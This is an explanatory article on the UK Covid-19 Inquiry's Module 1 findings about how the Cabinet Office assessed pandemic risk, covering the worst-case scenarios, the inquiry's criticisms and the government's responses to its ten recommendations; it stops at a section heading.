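# The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 findings on how the Cabinet Office assessed risk

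## What did the Inquiry examine, and how did the UK assess risk before Covid-19?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is a public inquiry into how the United Kingdom prepared for and responded to the coronavirus pandemic. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced it in May 2021 and appointed Baroness Hallett, a retired Court of Appeal judge, to chair it that December. He formally established it in June 2022 under the Inquiries Act 2005. The Inquiry divides its work into modules, and Module 1 examined resilience and preparedness, mainly between June 2009 and January 2020. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the Inquiry's first, set out the findings on 18 July 2024.

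The Inquiry is statutory, so it can compel people to hand over documents and testify on oath. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia instead set up expert commissions, most of which lack those powers. For Module 1 the Inquiry collected more than 100,000 documents and over 200 witness statements. It disclosed more than 18,000 of the documents to 28 "Core Participants", including government departments, health bodies and groups of bereaved families, who could suggest lines of enquiry. It heard 68 witnesses in public between 13 June and 20 July 2023. Before criticising anyone significantly, Hallett sent them a warning letter and gave them a chance to reply.

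Hallett concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", an influenza pandemic. She found serious faults in the risk assessment, in the many bodies meant to act on it, and in the advice to ministers. She thought groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way, had often undermined that advice. She made ten recommendations, including the regular use of red teams, which are outside groups that challenge a body's assumptions, evidence and plans. She agreed with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen.

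### Who assessed the risks

From 2001 to July 2022, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat handled civil emergencies at the centre of government. It was a unit of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and it ran the UK-wide risk assessment. Katharine Hammond, its director from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was principally a "co-ordinating" body. Under the lead government department model, one department owned each risk and led the planning for it. The Department for Transport was responsible for rail accidents, for example, and the Department of Health and Social Care (the Department of Health until January 2018) was responsible for pandemics. Hallett thought this arrangement unsuited to a whole-system civil emergency, meaning one so broad that it involves central, devolved and local government and the whole of society.

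The Secretariat produced three documents. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over the next five years and included most risks from human infectious disease. The National Security Risk Assessment looked 20 years ahead at broader security risks, including international ones. Both were classified. From 2008 the Secretariat also published the National Risk Register, a public version for local planners and businesses. In 2019 it merged the two classified assessments into one, which kept the name National Security Risk Assessment but gave the likelihood of each risk over only the next two years.

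### From a list of dangers to a score

*Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023) gave the Inquiry the fullest official account of the method. Hargreaves became the Secretariat's director in October 2020 and had not worked there during the years the Inquiry examined, so he relied on colleagues who had. He called the method "rigorous and tested".

The Cabinet Office began by asking departments which serious risks fell within their areas. For the 2019 assessment, a risk had to meet the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, be credible within two years, and be capable of causing significant harm and posing a major challenge to responders. Hallett records that in 2014 and 2016 officials also left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring at least once in five years. In 2019 they left out anything below 1 in 100,000 over one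 to two years. Most of the difference between the two thresholds comes from the shorter period. A chance of 1 in 20,000 over five years is about 1 in 100,000 a year, while the 2019 threshold is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year.

The department that owned a risk then wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. This is a challenging but plausible version of the risk, which officials use to estimate impact and likelihood and as a basis for planning. Hargreaves stressed that such a scenario is neither a prediction nor the most likely outcome. The assessment did not aim to list every possible event. Officials grouped similar risks and used one scenario to represent each group, so a scenario had to be representative as well as likely enough to meet the minimum likelihood for inclusion.

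The department then rated the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of several dimensions. In 2016 there were five: fatalities, casualties, economic cost, social disruption and psychological impact. By 2019 there were seven, including environmental damage, security and international relations. The department scored likelihood on the same scale and stated how confident it was in its judgements. The Cabinet Office used the scores to plot each risk on a five-by-five grid of impact against likelihood, so that ministers could compare risks as different as a flood and a cyber attack.

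A senior official in the department responsible for each risk cleared its entry on behalf of the Secretary of State. According to pages of the 2016 assessment that the Inquiry has since released (Cabinet Office, 2024), expert groups also challenged the evidence, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser oversaw the process, and the Prime Minister and a committee of ministers gave final agreement.

Local planners prepared for consequences that many emergencies share, such as excess deaths or disruption to transport, rather than for each risk in turn. The Secretariat drew up planning assumptions about these consequences and based the size of each on the risk that would make it worst. Hargreaves called the risks used in this way "driver risks". An influenza pandemic was the driver risk for fatalities in both 2016 and 2019. This made the influenza scenario more important than an ordinary entry,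 because anyone in the country who planned for mass deaths from any cause used its figures.

The 2016 assessment had one other entry for human disease at this level of concern, "emerging infectious diseases". For this entry, the Cabinet Office assumed a high consequence infectious disease, which typically kills a high share of patients, may be hard to detect quickly and needs a specialist response. It expected cases among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, and thought sustained spread in the UK unlikely. It had low confidence in this assessment, compared with high confidence in its influenza assessment.

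### The influenza estimate

Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018. In a note in his first-day briefing, the senior official Clara Swinson described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk. She put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3% in any year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

The 3% is simply three events divided by a hundred years. To turn it into a figure for the five years that the National Risk Assessment covered, take the chance of a year without a pandemic, 0.97, and multiply it by itself five times. That gives 0.86, the chance of five quiet years in a row. The chance of at least one pandemic is the remainder:

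1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

The chance of a pandemic during a full parliament was roughly one in seven, assuming the yearly risk was constant and each year was independent of the last.

The estimate of 3% a year is a reasonable central guess, but it rests on only three pandemics in a century. If pandemics arrive at random at a steady rate, that count is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to about 9% a year.

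The briefing also set the likelihood of milder influenza pandemics beside the death toll of the worst case, so it can be read as giving a 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths. Officials based the full 2016 entry, released as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2024), on the four influenza pandemics of the previous hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). Only the 1918 pandemic had killed as large a share of its patients as the worst case assumed, so the entry put the worst case at 1% a year, or about 1 in 20 over five years. Its rate of three per century was for milder pandemics, with deaths in the tens of thousands. Multiplying 3% by 750,000 gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, whereas using the worst case's own likelihood gives about 7,500.

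The death toll is also based on assumptions that half the population falls ill, which the 2016 entry took to be 30 million people, and that 2.5% of them die. That makes 750,000 deaths. About 500,000 people die in the UK in a normal year, according to the Cabinet Office and Department of Health & Social Care's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023). The calculation did not account for any government response. A modelling group that advised the Department of Health had recommended the figure for national planning, but the officials who wrote the entry conceded that combining the two rates could mislead, since very high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together. They told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 additional deaths across the UK, or around 3,000 in an area of 700,000 people.

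In 2019 the worst case rose to 820,000 deaths. The disease had not become any worse on paper. In the new entry, which the Inquiry released as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), officials kept the same two rates and applied them to a population of 65.6 million, so that 32.8 million people fell ill. Both entries also sketched a milder and a more severe version of the risk:

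| Assessment | Version of the pandemic | Likelihood | UK deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Milder | About 15% over five years | Tens of thousands |
| 2016 | Reasonable worst case | About 1 in 20 over five years | Up to 750,000 |
| 2016 | More severe | No more than 1 in 200 over five years | Millions |
| 2019 | Moderate, like 1957 and 1968 | 2% a year | 65,600 |
| 2019 | Reasonable worst case | 1–2% a year | 820,000 |
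| 2019 | More severe, killing 10% of patients | None given | 3.28 million |

Even at 1 in 200, the more severe version in 2016 would have been a hundred times more likely than the minimum for inclusion, so improbability was not why officials left it out. It appeared within the influenza entry as a range on the grid, while the scores and planning assumptions came from the worst case alone.

In 2016 influenza scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, an overall rating of "very high". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024) lists the same scores for 2014. In 2019 the likelihood score dropped to 3. The officials responsible explained that the risk had not fallen and that they had only shortened the period the score covered. Their yearly estimate for the worst case had, if anything, risen, from about 1% to between 1% and 2%. A reader who compared the 2016 and 2019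 grids without the explanatory note would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Health is largely a matter for the devolved governments, and each could have assessed the risk to its own population. Hallett found that they essentially copied the UK method.

Scotland came closest to a separate risk assessment. John Swinney, then Deputy First Minister, commissioned the Scottish Risk Assessment in 2015, and its only edition appeared in 2018. Gillian Russell, the director of safer communities, told the Inquiry that her colleagues had started from the UK assessment and considered what a Scottish one should look like "on the back of that". In practice, they replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Northern Ireland produced assessments on the UK model in 2009 and 2013, then nothing until 2022.

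The Welsh Government had no national risk register. Mark Drakeford, First Minister from 2018 to 2024, said that for some purposes it was sensible for Wales to rely on the UK government's expertise and capacity. His argument is fair for virology, since a new influenza strain behaves in much the same way in Cardiff as in London, but weaker for predicting who would fall ill and who would cope. The Welsh Government kept a corporate register of risks to its own work, but by 2019 this no longer mentioned pandemic influenza and covered every kind of emergency with the phrase "disruption event".

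In Hallett's view, the copied assessments failed to account for how a given emergency would affect each nation, with its own levels of ill health, economy and social conditions. She argued that separate assessments, including one for England, would have shown in advance how to tailor the response. No government had made an assessment of the kind she describes, so it is hard to say how much difference one would have made. A better assessment would also not have been enough by itself. In its 2018/2019 risk register, Northern Ireland's Department of Health warned that inadequate planning might leave the health and social care sector unable to respond to an emergency. Too little was done in response, and the Inquiry heard that the department did not have the resources to act on the warning.

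## What did the Inquiry find wrong with the risk assessment?

Hallett found five flaws in the way the UK assessed risk. The devolved governments had copied the method, so their assessments had the same flaws. Officials relied on one pandemic scenario, and they planned for the deaths it would cause instead of asking how to stop the disease spreading. They also neglected the harm a response might do, the people most likely to suffer, and what the country could do in an emergency.

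### One pandemic scenario

The assessments contained two scenarios for human disease. Hallett set out the figures for each:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Emerging infectious disease: deaths | Emerging infectious disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
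| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, officials put the death toll of an influenza pandemic at 4,100 times that of an emerging infectious disease. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and by June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving it had passed 225,000, more than 1,100 times the 2019 figure for that category and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

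These numbers are not directly comparable. The figure of 820,000 deaths was for a pandemic without countermeasures, while the figure of 200 was based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The Covid-19 count covers more than three years that included lockdowns and vaccination. Hallett's table of past pandemics estimates that the virus eventually infected over 90% of people and killed between 0.67% and 1.18% of those infected. In the population of 65.6 million that officials used in 2019, those rates would mean roughly 400,000 to 700,000 deaths without countermeasures. This calculation is crude, because a single wave would infect fewer people and overwhelmed hospitals would save fewer of them. Still, it suggests that the influenza scenario was about the right size, although it was for the wrong kind of disease.

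Officials based the figure of 200 deaths on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and killed about a tenth of its 8,096 known patients. In the 2014 entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, they assumed 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 10%. This was pessimistic for SARS, which had caused four UK cases and no deaths. But Martin Hibberd, a professor of emerging infectious disease, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry* that health workers could contain SARS because most patients showed symptoms before they could infect anyone. By using SARS as the model for every new disease other than influenza, officials assumed that containment would always work.

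That left nothing for a new virus that was not influenza and escaped containment. Planners could count on stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, and on a vaccine after perhaps four to six months. They could count on isolating patients for a disease like SARS. Officials faced this gap on 10 February 2020, when the secretariat of SAGE, the government's emergency scientific advisory group, drew up *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020). The paper gave influenza figures for hospital cases, critical care and deaths, and listed drugs and vaccines, but marked all of these "Unknown" for the new coronavirus. That was honest at the time, but if a scenario for a non-influenza pandemic had already existed, officials would have had provisional figures to work from.

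The Department of Health had some warning that SARS was a weak basis for planning. In 2013 its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens described a new respiratory disease as "likely", but declined to estimate its likelihood or impact further. Hallett thought the department then made a "significant error" by adopting SARS as the only model.

In its closing statement to the Inquiry, the Cabinet Office (2023) replied that the 2019 assessment had allowed for something worse than its main scenario. Officials had written that an emerging airborne disease could possibly spread between people in a sustained way, and their range of uncertainty extended to a catastrophic impact. According to a form released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they had also sketched three variations on the main scenario, but these dealt with diseases that spread by other routes. None of this changed the main scenario's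 figure of 200 deaths, and the numbers used for planning came from the main scenarios.

### The plan nobody could find

From 2008 to 2019, the UK-wide assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, which would be the basis for handling any future outbreak. The Inquiry asked for this plan, but the government never produced a UK-wide plan for SARS, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS, another coronavirus disease) or any other high consequence infectious disease. Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

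She did receive two narrower documents. The Health Protection Agency had written an interim plan for its own response to SARS in December 2003. Its successor, Public Health England, wrote an interim MERS plan in 2014 and marked it as internal. Neither was a UK-wide strategy that covered the effects on hospitals and wider society, or measures such as mandatory quarantine and border controls.

Other SARS plans may once have existed, even though the government did not produce them, because the Health Protection Agency designed its 2003 plan for use alongside plans held by the UK health departments and the NHS. But a plan that the government could not find when legally required to disclose it would have been of little use in January 2020. For over a decade, anyone who consulted the assessments had reason to believe that this part of the work was done.

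### Was one scenario defensible?

The Cabinet Office argued that its emphasis on influenza reflected scientific opinion. Hallett accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to include both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS. She criticised officials for including nothing else. Her criticism seems right, because expert agreement about the greatest risk is a good reason to plan for it first, but not to leave out the next greatest.

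In her witness statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), Katharine Hammond, the Secretariat's former director, made the more practical objection that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to prepare for several kinds of pandemic. Nobody can plan for everything, she argued, so the UK used its risk assessment to work out what capabilities it might need and relied on adapting them quickly. She also conceded that a scenario closer to Covid-19 would have left the Secretariat better prepared. As she understood it, the influenza scenario differed from Covid-19 in two main ways. Influenza had known treatments, which the UK had stockpiled, and Covid-19 spread somewhat faster and sometimes without symptoms. Had officials assumed faster or symptomless spread, they might have planned for lockdowns and their economic effects.

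Hallett did not estimate the resources that extra scenarios would have needed, so she never fully answered the point about capacity. The Royal Academy of Engineering, whose review is described below, also warned that a broader set of scenarios would need adequate resources. Hammond's argument is persuasive against writing a full plan for every conceivable pandemic, but much weaker against adding one more scenario, especially as she could state the missing assumptions in two sentences.

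Several government bodies, and Matt Hancock, called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this. Four large outbreaks of high consequence infectious disease had stopped short of a pandemic earlier in the century, and coronaviruses had caused three of them. Jimmy Whitworth, one of her expert witnesses, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Two others, David Alexander and Bruce Mann, said that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. *Expert Report on Resilience and Preparedness* (Alexander and Mann, 2023) disclosed that Mann had directed the Secretariat from 2004 to 2009, though his view was hardly convenient for his old unit.

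SARS and MERS had not become pandemics, so it was reasonable for officials to think a coronavirus pandemic less likely than an influenza pandemic, but not to think it inconceivable. The government's own documents are also hard to reconcile with the "black swan" claim. Officials could not have known when a pandemic would come or how bad it would be, but the 2019 entry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2023), noted that more than 30 new diseases had appeared in 30 years and warned that such a disease might spread in a sustained way.

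### A range of scenarios, or the likeliest one?

In January 2021 the Secretariat commissioned the first external review of the method from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The reviewers finished that September and made 13 recommendations, which they later published in *Building resilience*. They found that the method depended on several assumptions, and it was unclear whether anyone had explained these to the departments. One was that a country equipped for the worst case could also handle milder, more likely versions of the same risk. This is plausible for floods, where a defence built for a high river also holds back a lower one, but it fails when two versions of a risk differ in kind, as influenza and Covid-19 do. The reviewers therefore recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk.

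They also recommended that officials stop setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because it can rarely be estimated with confidence for uncommon events. They wanted officials to give more weight to a risk's impact and to how prepared the country was for it. Hallett agreed, as did two former Government Chief Scientific Advisers, Mark Walport and Patrick Vallance. The advice is sound, but it would not have corrected the failure to assess the risk of a pandemic like Covid-19. A "reasonable bet" is far more likely than 1 in 100,000, the minimum likelihood for including a risk in 2019. Officials missed a non-influenza pandemic because they had grouped every new disease under SARS, not because they had calculated that such a pandemic was too unlikely. Governments also cannot ignore likelihood altogether, since they have to divide a limited budget between many possible disasters.

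Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two epidemiologists who write Trust the Evidence, a newsletter critical of pandemic policy, instead argued in *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* that modelling by a closed group of experts had let the worst case dominate, while the risks of lockdown were ignored. They preferred an option that Deirdre Hine had described in her 2010 review of the swine flu response, which was to judge the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary.

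Hallett also cited Hine, who had worried that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction, but Hallett wanted planners to consider several scenarios, up to and beyond the worst case. Her approach is better suited to planning in advance, because stockpiles and laboratories take longer to build than an outbreak takes to spread. Hine was discussing how to resource a response, when planners can watch events, in the passage that Heneghan and Jefferson quote. The more likely pandemic in the 2016 assessment was also the milder one, with tens of thousands of deaths, so planning for it would have left the UK with even less in reserve. Heneghan and Jefferson make a stronger case about lockdowns, where Hallett largely agreed with them.

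### Planning for the deaths

Hancock told the Inquiry that the published register had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill, without mentioning anything that might prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine". Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor as Health Secretary, agreed. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed. He thought the government had paid too little attention to how to stop a pandemic early, but that it was sensible to have a plan in case everything else failed.

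In the 2016 entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, officials explained that they had left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effect of any measure would depend on the virus and was therefore hard to predict. The Cabinet Office added that the assessment was never meant to propose measures. The section on flooding did not specify flood defences either, and the department responsible for each risk had to decide how to reduce it.

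This argument has some merit, because a figure for deaths without countermeasures is the right starting point for working out how many lives a measure might save. But somebody then has to do that calculation. The Cabinet Office left prevention to the Department of Health, which had already concluded that prevention would mostly fail and had largely ruled the calculation out. Its 2011 influenza strategy said that the virus would inevitably spread and that planners could not rely on local restrictions to "buy time".

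Hallett also pointed out that officials had allowed for contact tracing only in the smaller of the two disease scenarios. They never considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as a first step.

Some scientists doubt that the choice of virus was the main problem. Thomas House, a statistician who sat on a government modelling committee during the pandemic, told the Science Media Centre that "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him, partly because the UK had never planned to treat every influenza pandemic as mild. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Oxford, thought the plans were unfit "as much for flu as for other viruses" and pointed out that they did not consider holding back the wave of infection while scientists prepared vaccines. If Fraser is right, Hallett's phrase about preparing for "the wrong pandemic" understates the failure,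 because the UK was also badly prepared for a severe influenza pandemic.

### Harm from the response

Hallett found that officials had essentially assessed each emergency on its own. But one emergency can set off another, which Alexander called a "cascading" risk, or two can coincide and make each other worse, which he called a "compound" risk. The response can also do damage. Hallett gave the example of a government that restricts daily life to control a disease, borrows heavily to support people who cannot work, and then cannot afford the healthcare they need.

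Hammond accepted at the hearings that the assessment contained nothing to help the country prepare for lockdowns or a massive economic shock, according to openDemocracy's *Lockdowns not considered in UK’s emergency plans, Covid inquiry hears*. Officials had estimated the cost of the 2019 influenza scenario at £2.35 trillion, or 131% of a year's national income. But they had assumed no countermeasures, so this figure cannot include the cost of any.

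In April 2022 a new cross-government board on pandemic diseases called the lack of a full risk assessment for such measures "a significant gap". It noted that the economy had shrunk by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Hallett divided the blame among the Secretariat, the health department and the Treasury, which had helped review the economic effects of the scenarios.

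House noted that experts had long had serious doubts about lockdown-style measures, including whether they would work and how much they would harm wellbeing. Those doubts were a good reason to study the measures in advance. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the UK and Scottish governments, said that without such work it was "almost impossible" to know whether lockdowns were proportionate. Both critics and supporters of the lockdowns therefore have reason to regret that this work was not done.

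Correcting it completely would be difficult, because a register of 100 risks contains 4,950 possible pairs, before counting chains of three or more. Hallett acknowledged that this work would be demanding. But the link between a dangerous epidemic and restrictions on daily life was not obscure, and officials could have examined it without mapping all the others.

### The people most at risk

The damage an epidemic does depends partly on how healthy people are when it arrives. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the Inquiry's experts on health inequalities, said the UK entered the pandemic with depleted public services, stalled improvements in health and declining health among the poorest. Hallett found that the risk assessment took little account of this. In the 2019 influenza entry, officials wrote only a short section on vulnerable groups and concentrated on public services and staffing. Across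 the system, they considered age and existing illness but too few of the other things that put people at risk, such as poverty.

The guidance gave planners little help in identifying vulnerable people. In one document the Cabinet Office recognised people with mobility or mental health problems, children and pregnant women as vulnerable. In another it described vulnerable people as those "less able to help themselves" in an emergency. Officials on the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board noticed in February 2018 that the term needed clarifying, but did not do enough about it.

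Hallett wanted a single UK definition that was broad and adaptable but included the characteristics protected by equality law. This might be no less vague than the definitions she criticised. Her suggestion of more local risk assessment looks more useful, since local officials are more likely to know who lives alone or in crowded housing. A very good assessment might have shown in advance where help would be needed first, but it could not have reversed years of worsening health.

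### What the country could actually do

Finally, Hallett criticised officials for not connecting the assessment to the country's actual capabilities. She thought they should identify a risk, build what was needed to meet it, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities they had. For example, if the UK could test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, a pandemic would probably do less harm, and the assessment should reflect that. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly proposed a grid that would plot each risk's impact against the country's preparedness for it instead of its likelihood.

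The risk assessment already led to some practical preparation. Hammond's witness statement describes a programme that compared 22 national capabilities, such as dealing with mass casualties, with a sample of risks from the assessment. Officials also used the influenza scenario to find out how far the country fell short on managing deaths, and they drew up a framework for temporary mortuaries that proved useful during Covid-19. But they were preparing for a disease that nobody would stop, so the assessment led them to plan for mortuaries rather than mass testing.

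The emerging disease scenario could have led officials to consider contact tracing. In 2014 they expected to follow up 100 contacts for every confirmed case, or 200,000 people for 2,000 cases. Even an outbreak this small was a reason to ask how many contacts the country could trace, and how quickly it could expand the system for a larger one.

### The 2022 assessment

The government rewrote the National Security Risk Assessment in 2022, adopting parts of the Academy's review. In the chapter on disease, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), officials replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic and raised their estimates of the likelihood of a pandemic and of an emerging infectious disease. The Cabinet Office said the new scenario allowed for spread by people with and without symptoms.

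Hallett welcomed this, but considered the improvements unfinished. She wanted the government to show that its scenarios covered a representative range of what could go wrong, and that it had not chosen them mainly by likelihood. A generic pandemic is better for this than an influenza pandemic, but it is still one scenario. For animal diseases, by contrast, officials assessed variations for four pathogens. Other parts of government have also continued to rely on single scenarios. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) still uses a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

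She found less progress on the other flaws. The 2022 assessment did not appear to mention interconnected risks, although the Cabinet Office had begun a pilot scheme on them. It included new guidance on vulnerable groups, which she called a positive development, but the guidance dealt mainly with the direct effects of an emergency. It did not explain what harm a response might do to the same people or how to reduce that harm. The government had promised a separate process for long-term risks but had published few details by December 2023. She could not tell what the government was doing to connect the assessment to the country's capabilities.

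The Academy was more positive, and reported that the government had implemented many of the Academy's recommendations in the 2022 assessment. Both judgements can be true, because Hallett was concerned with the five flaws, while several of the Academy's recommendations dealt with other matters, such as communication and data. Outsiders can do little to check either judgement, because the full assessment remains classified.

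## What did the Inquiry recommend, and what have governments done?

Hallett published her ten recommendations on 18 July 2024 and asked governments to respond within six months. The UK government responded on 16 January 2025. It said it "broadly agrees" with her, but it kept the lead government department model, which she wanted to abolish for whole-system civil emergencies, and postponed a decision on an independent statutory body.

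A public inquiry cannot force a government to follow its recommendations. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Hallett's team asks each institution to publish its plans and a timetable, and writes again to any that do not.

The table below summarises the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's ten recommendations and the UK Government's formal response (2025). Most of the last column comes from the Cabinet Office's progress update of 8 July 2025, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). The minister Thomas-Symonds sent a further update to the parliamentary libraries in January 2026 (*Ministerial Authorisation letter*, 2026), so some entries dated July 2025 may be out of date.

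| Recommendation | What Hallett asked for | UK government's answer, January 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simpler structures | In each government, one ministerial committee under the leader or deputy leader and one group of senior officials, within 12 months; fewer supporting bodies within 24 | Agreed, and pointed to a committee it had set up in July 2024 | Government closed it, July 2025 |
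| 2. Cabinet Office leadership | Abolish the lead government department model for whole-system civil emergencies; put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them | Offered a larger Cabinet Office role but kept the model | Cabinet Office leads jointly with the department, July 2025 |
| 3. Risk assessment | Stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios; adopt an approach with six new elements; assess each nation separately | Agreed to keep improving, but kept the reasonable worst case as a benchmark | Review of the method due to begin in late 2025; pilot of an alternative in development |
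| 4. UK-wide strategy | One strategy for all whole-system civil emergencies, reassessed at least every three years | Shared the aims, but called a single strategy unwieldy | Resilience Action Plan, July 2025; separate pandemic strategy, March 2026 |
| 5. Data and research | Data systems ready before a pandemic and tested in exercises; research projects ready to start | Agreed, and listed work under way | New monitor of biological threats in use; data-sharing agreement with devolved governments awaiting signature, July 2025 |
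| 6. Pandemic exercise | A UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering every stage of a pandemic | Agreed to regular exercises, without a three-year cycle | Three phases held in autumn 2025; a fourth planned for summer 2026 |
| 7. Lessons from exercises | For every exercise, a report within three months and an action plan within six; one UK-wide online archive | Agreed to publish findings from the largest exercises, in up to 12 months | Archive still at the testing stage, July 2025 |
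| 8. Reports to legislatures | A report at least every three years on risks, costs, vulnerable people and progress | Agreed, and kept its annual statement to Parliament | Government closed it, July 2025 |
| 9. Red teams | Regular challenge by teams from outside government and the Civil Service | Agreed that red teams work, and offered to strengthen its own | Broader capability due in autumn 2026 |
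| 10. Independent statutory body | A permanent body to advise on preparedness and assess it; an interim version within 12 months | Accepted the need for independent advice, but postponed the decision | Government refused a statutory body in July 2025 and chose expert panels |

By July 2025 the government had closed two of the ten recommendations. Hallett had recommended regular reports to legislatures, and the government's annual statement is more frequent than she asked. But she also wanted the reports to include a cost–benefit analysis of accepting each risk and a list of the recommendations that ministers had rejected. The government said the statement covered current risks, preparedness and what it was doing in response, but did not mention the analysis or the list.

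### Who is in charge

The government's new ministerial committee is the National Security Council (Resilience). The Health Secretary is a permanent member, as Hallett asked, and a board of senior officials from across government meets monthly to support it. However, the committee's chair is the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, rather than the Prime Minister or their deputy. The chair's rank probably matters most when the committee has to overrule a large department or get money from the Treasury.

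Hallett had also given governments until July 2026 to cut the number of supporting committees. The UK government closed the recommendation a year early. The Cabinet Office reported that it had "refreshed" the arrangements for each catastrophic risk, but did not say how many committees it had merged or abolished.

The disagreement over the lead government department model is more serious. The government argued that the department with daily responsibility for a subject has the expertise and contacts to plan for it, and that duplicating this work at the centre would blur responsibilities. It gave the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore power, other departments would deal with the effects on schools or hospitals, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

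In a letter to ministers on 19 March 2025, Hallett replied that the evidence had "demonstrated overwhelmingly" that a department at the heart of government must lead (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). She had found that other departments had limited ability to oversee and coordinate the whole of government. She said it was unclear what the Cabinet Office's larger role would involve.

In April 2025 the government published the Amber Book, its manual for central crisis management. The Cabinet Office now jointly leads on each whole-system risk and co-chairs some of the planning boards with the responsible department. It has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for taking over the response.

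These changes answer some of Hallett's objection. But the power cut example is about responding to an emergency, when even the old model allowed the centre to take over. Hallett also objected to how the model worked in preparing for one, when a single department has to persuade the others to plan. The Cabinet Office can now help with that, but with two departments leading, it may be harder to say which was responsible if a plan is missing.

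### What has changed in the risk assessment

Officials now update entries in the National Security Risk Assessment several times a year. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office published a new National Risk Register, the first to follow this system. More frequent updates help with risks that change quickly, but they matter less than the six elements Hallett asked for. They would not have corrected the pandemic entries, which officials revised repeatedly without questioning the underlying assumptions.

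She wanted officials to assess a wider range of scenarios. The government replied that its guidance already required departments to produce several, and that it presented variations separately where they needed very different plans. It promised to make these variations more prominent. But it still considered a reasonable worst-case scenario the right benchmark for capabilities that could be used against many risks. This makes sense for capabilities such as emergency accommodation, which people need after a flood or a fire, but is less convincing for pandemics, which can differ in kind from one another.

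On prevention, the government promised to set out the assumptions behind each entry more clearly during 2025. Readers could then see whether a death toll accounted for any countermeasures, but not how many deaths a given countermeasure might prevent, which is closer to what Hallett wanted. The government also pointed to the UK Health Security Agency's separate assessment of health risks, which was exploring scenarios that account for countermeasures.

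There has been more progress on assessing how risks combine. The government said it added an analysis of linked risks in 2023. These are risks that can cause each other or do much more damage together. It has also built a digital version of the assessment that shows these links. In July 2025 Cabinet Office teams could use it, but the departments responsible for the risks were still waiting for access. Those departments write the scenarios, so the tool can do little to improve the scenarios until the departments have it.

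The government set up a separate process for long-term risks and in July 2025 published its first public analysis of "chronic" risks. It covers 26 of them, in areas including security, the environment and the economy. Hallett had also asked how long-term and short-term risks might affect each other. The government shared the classified version of the analysis across departments to help them consider this.

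The assessment of vulnerable people has changed most. Officials issued new guidance in October 2024 and created a panel of experts to challenge what departments write. With the Office for National Statistics, they also built a tool that estimates how many people a particular emergency would put at risk. In July 2025 the tool did not cover pandemics, but the Cabinet Office planned to add them by the end of the year, along with data on people that lockdowns and similar measures might harm. That would let officials estimate the harm from a response as well as from a disease, which they could not do before Covid-19.

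Finally, Hallett wanted the assessment to reflect what the country could actually do. The government agreed to pilot, by 2026, a 2021 proposal from the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess preparedness instead of likelihood. By July 2025 it had started work with the Academy and was recruiting advisers.

### Challenge from outside

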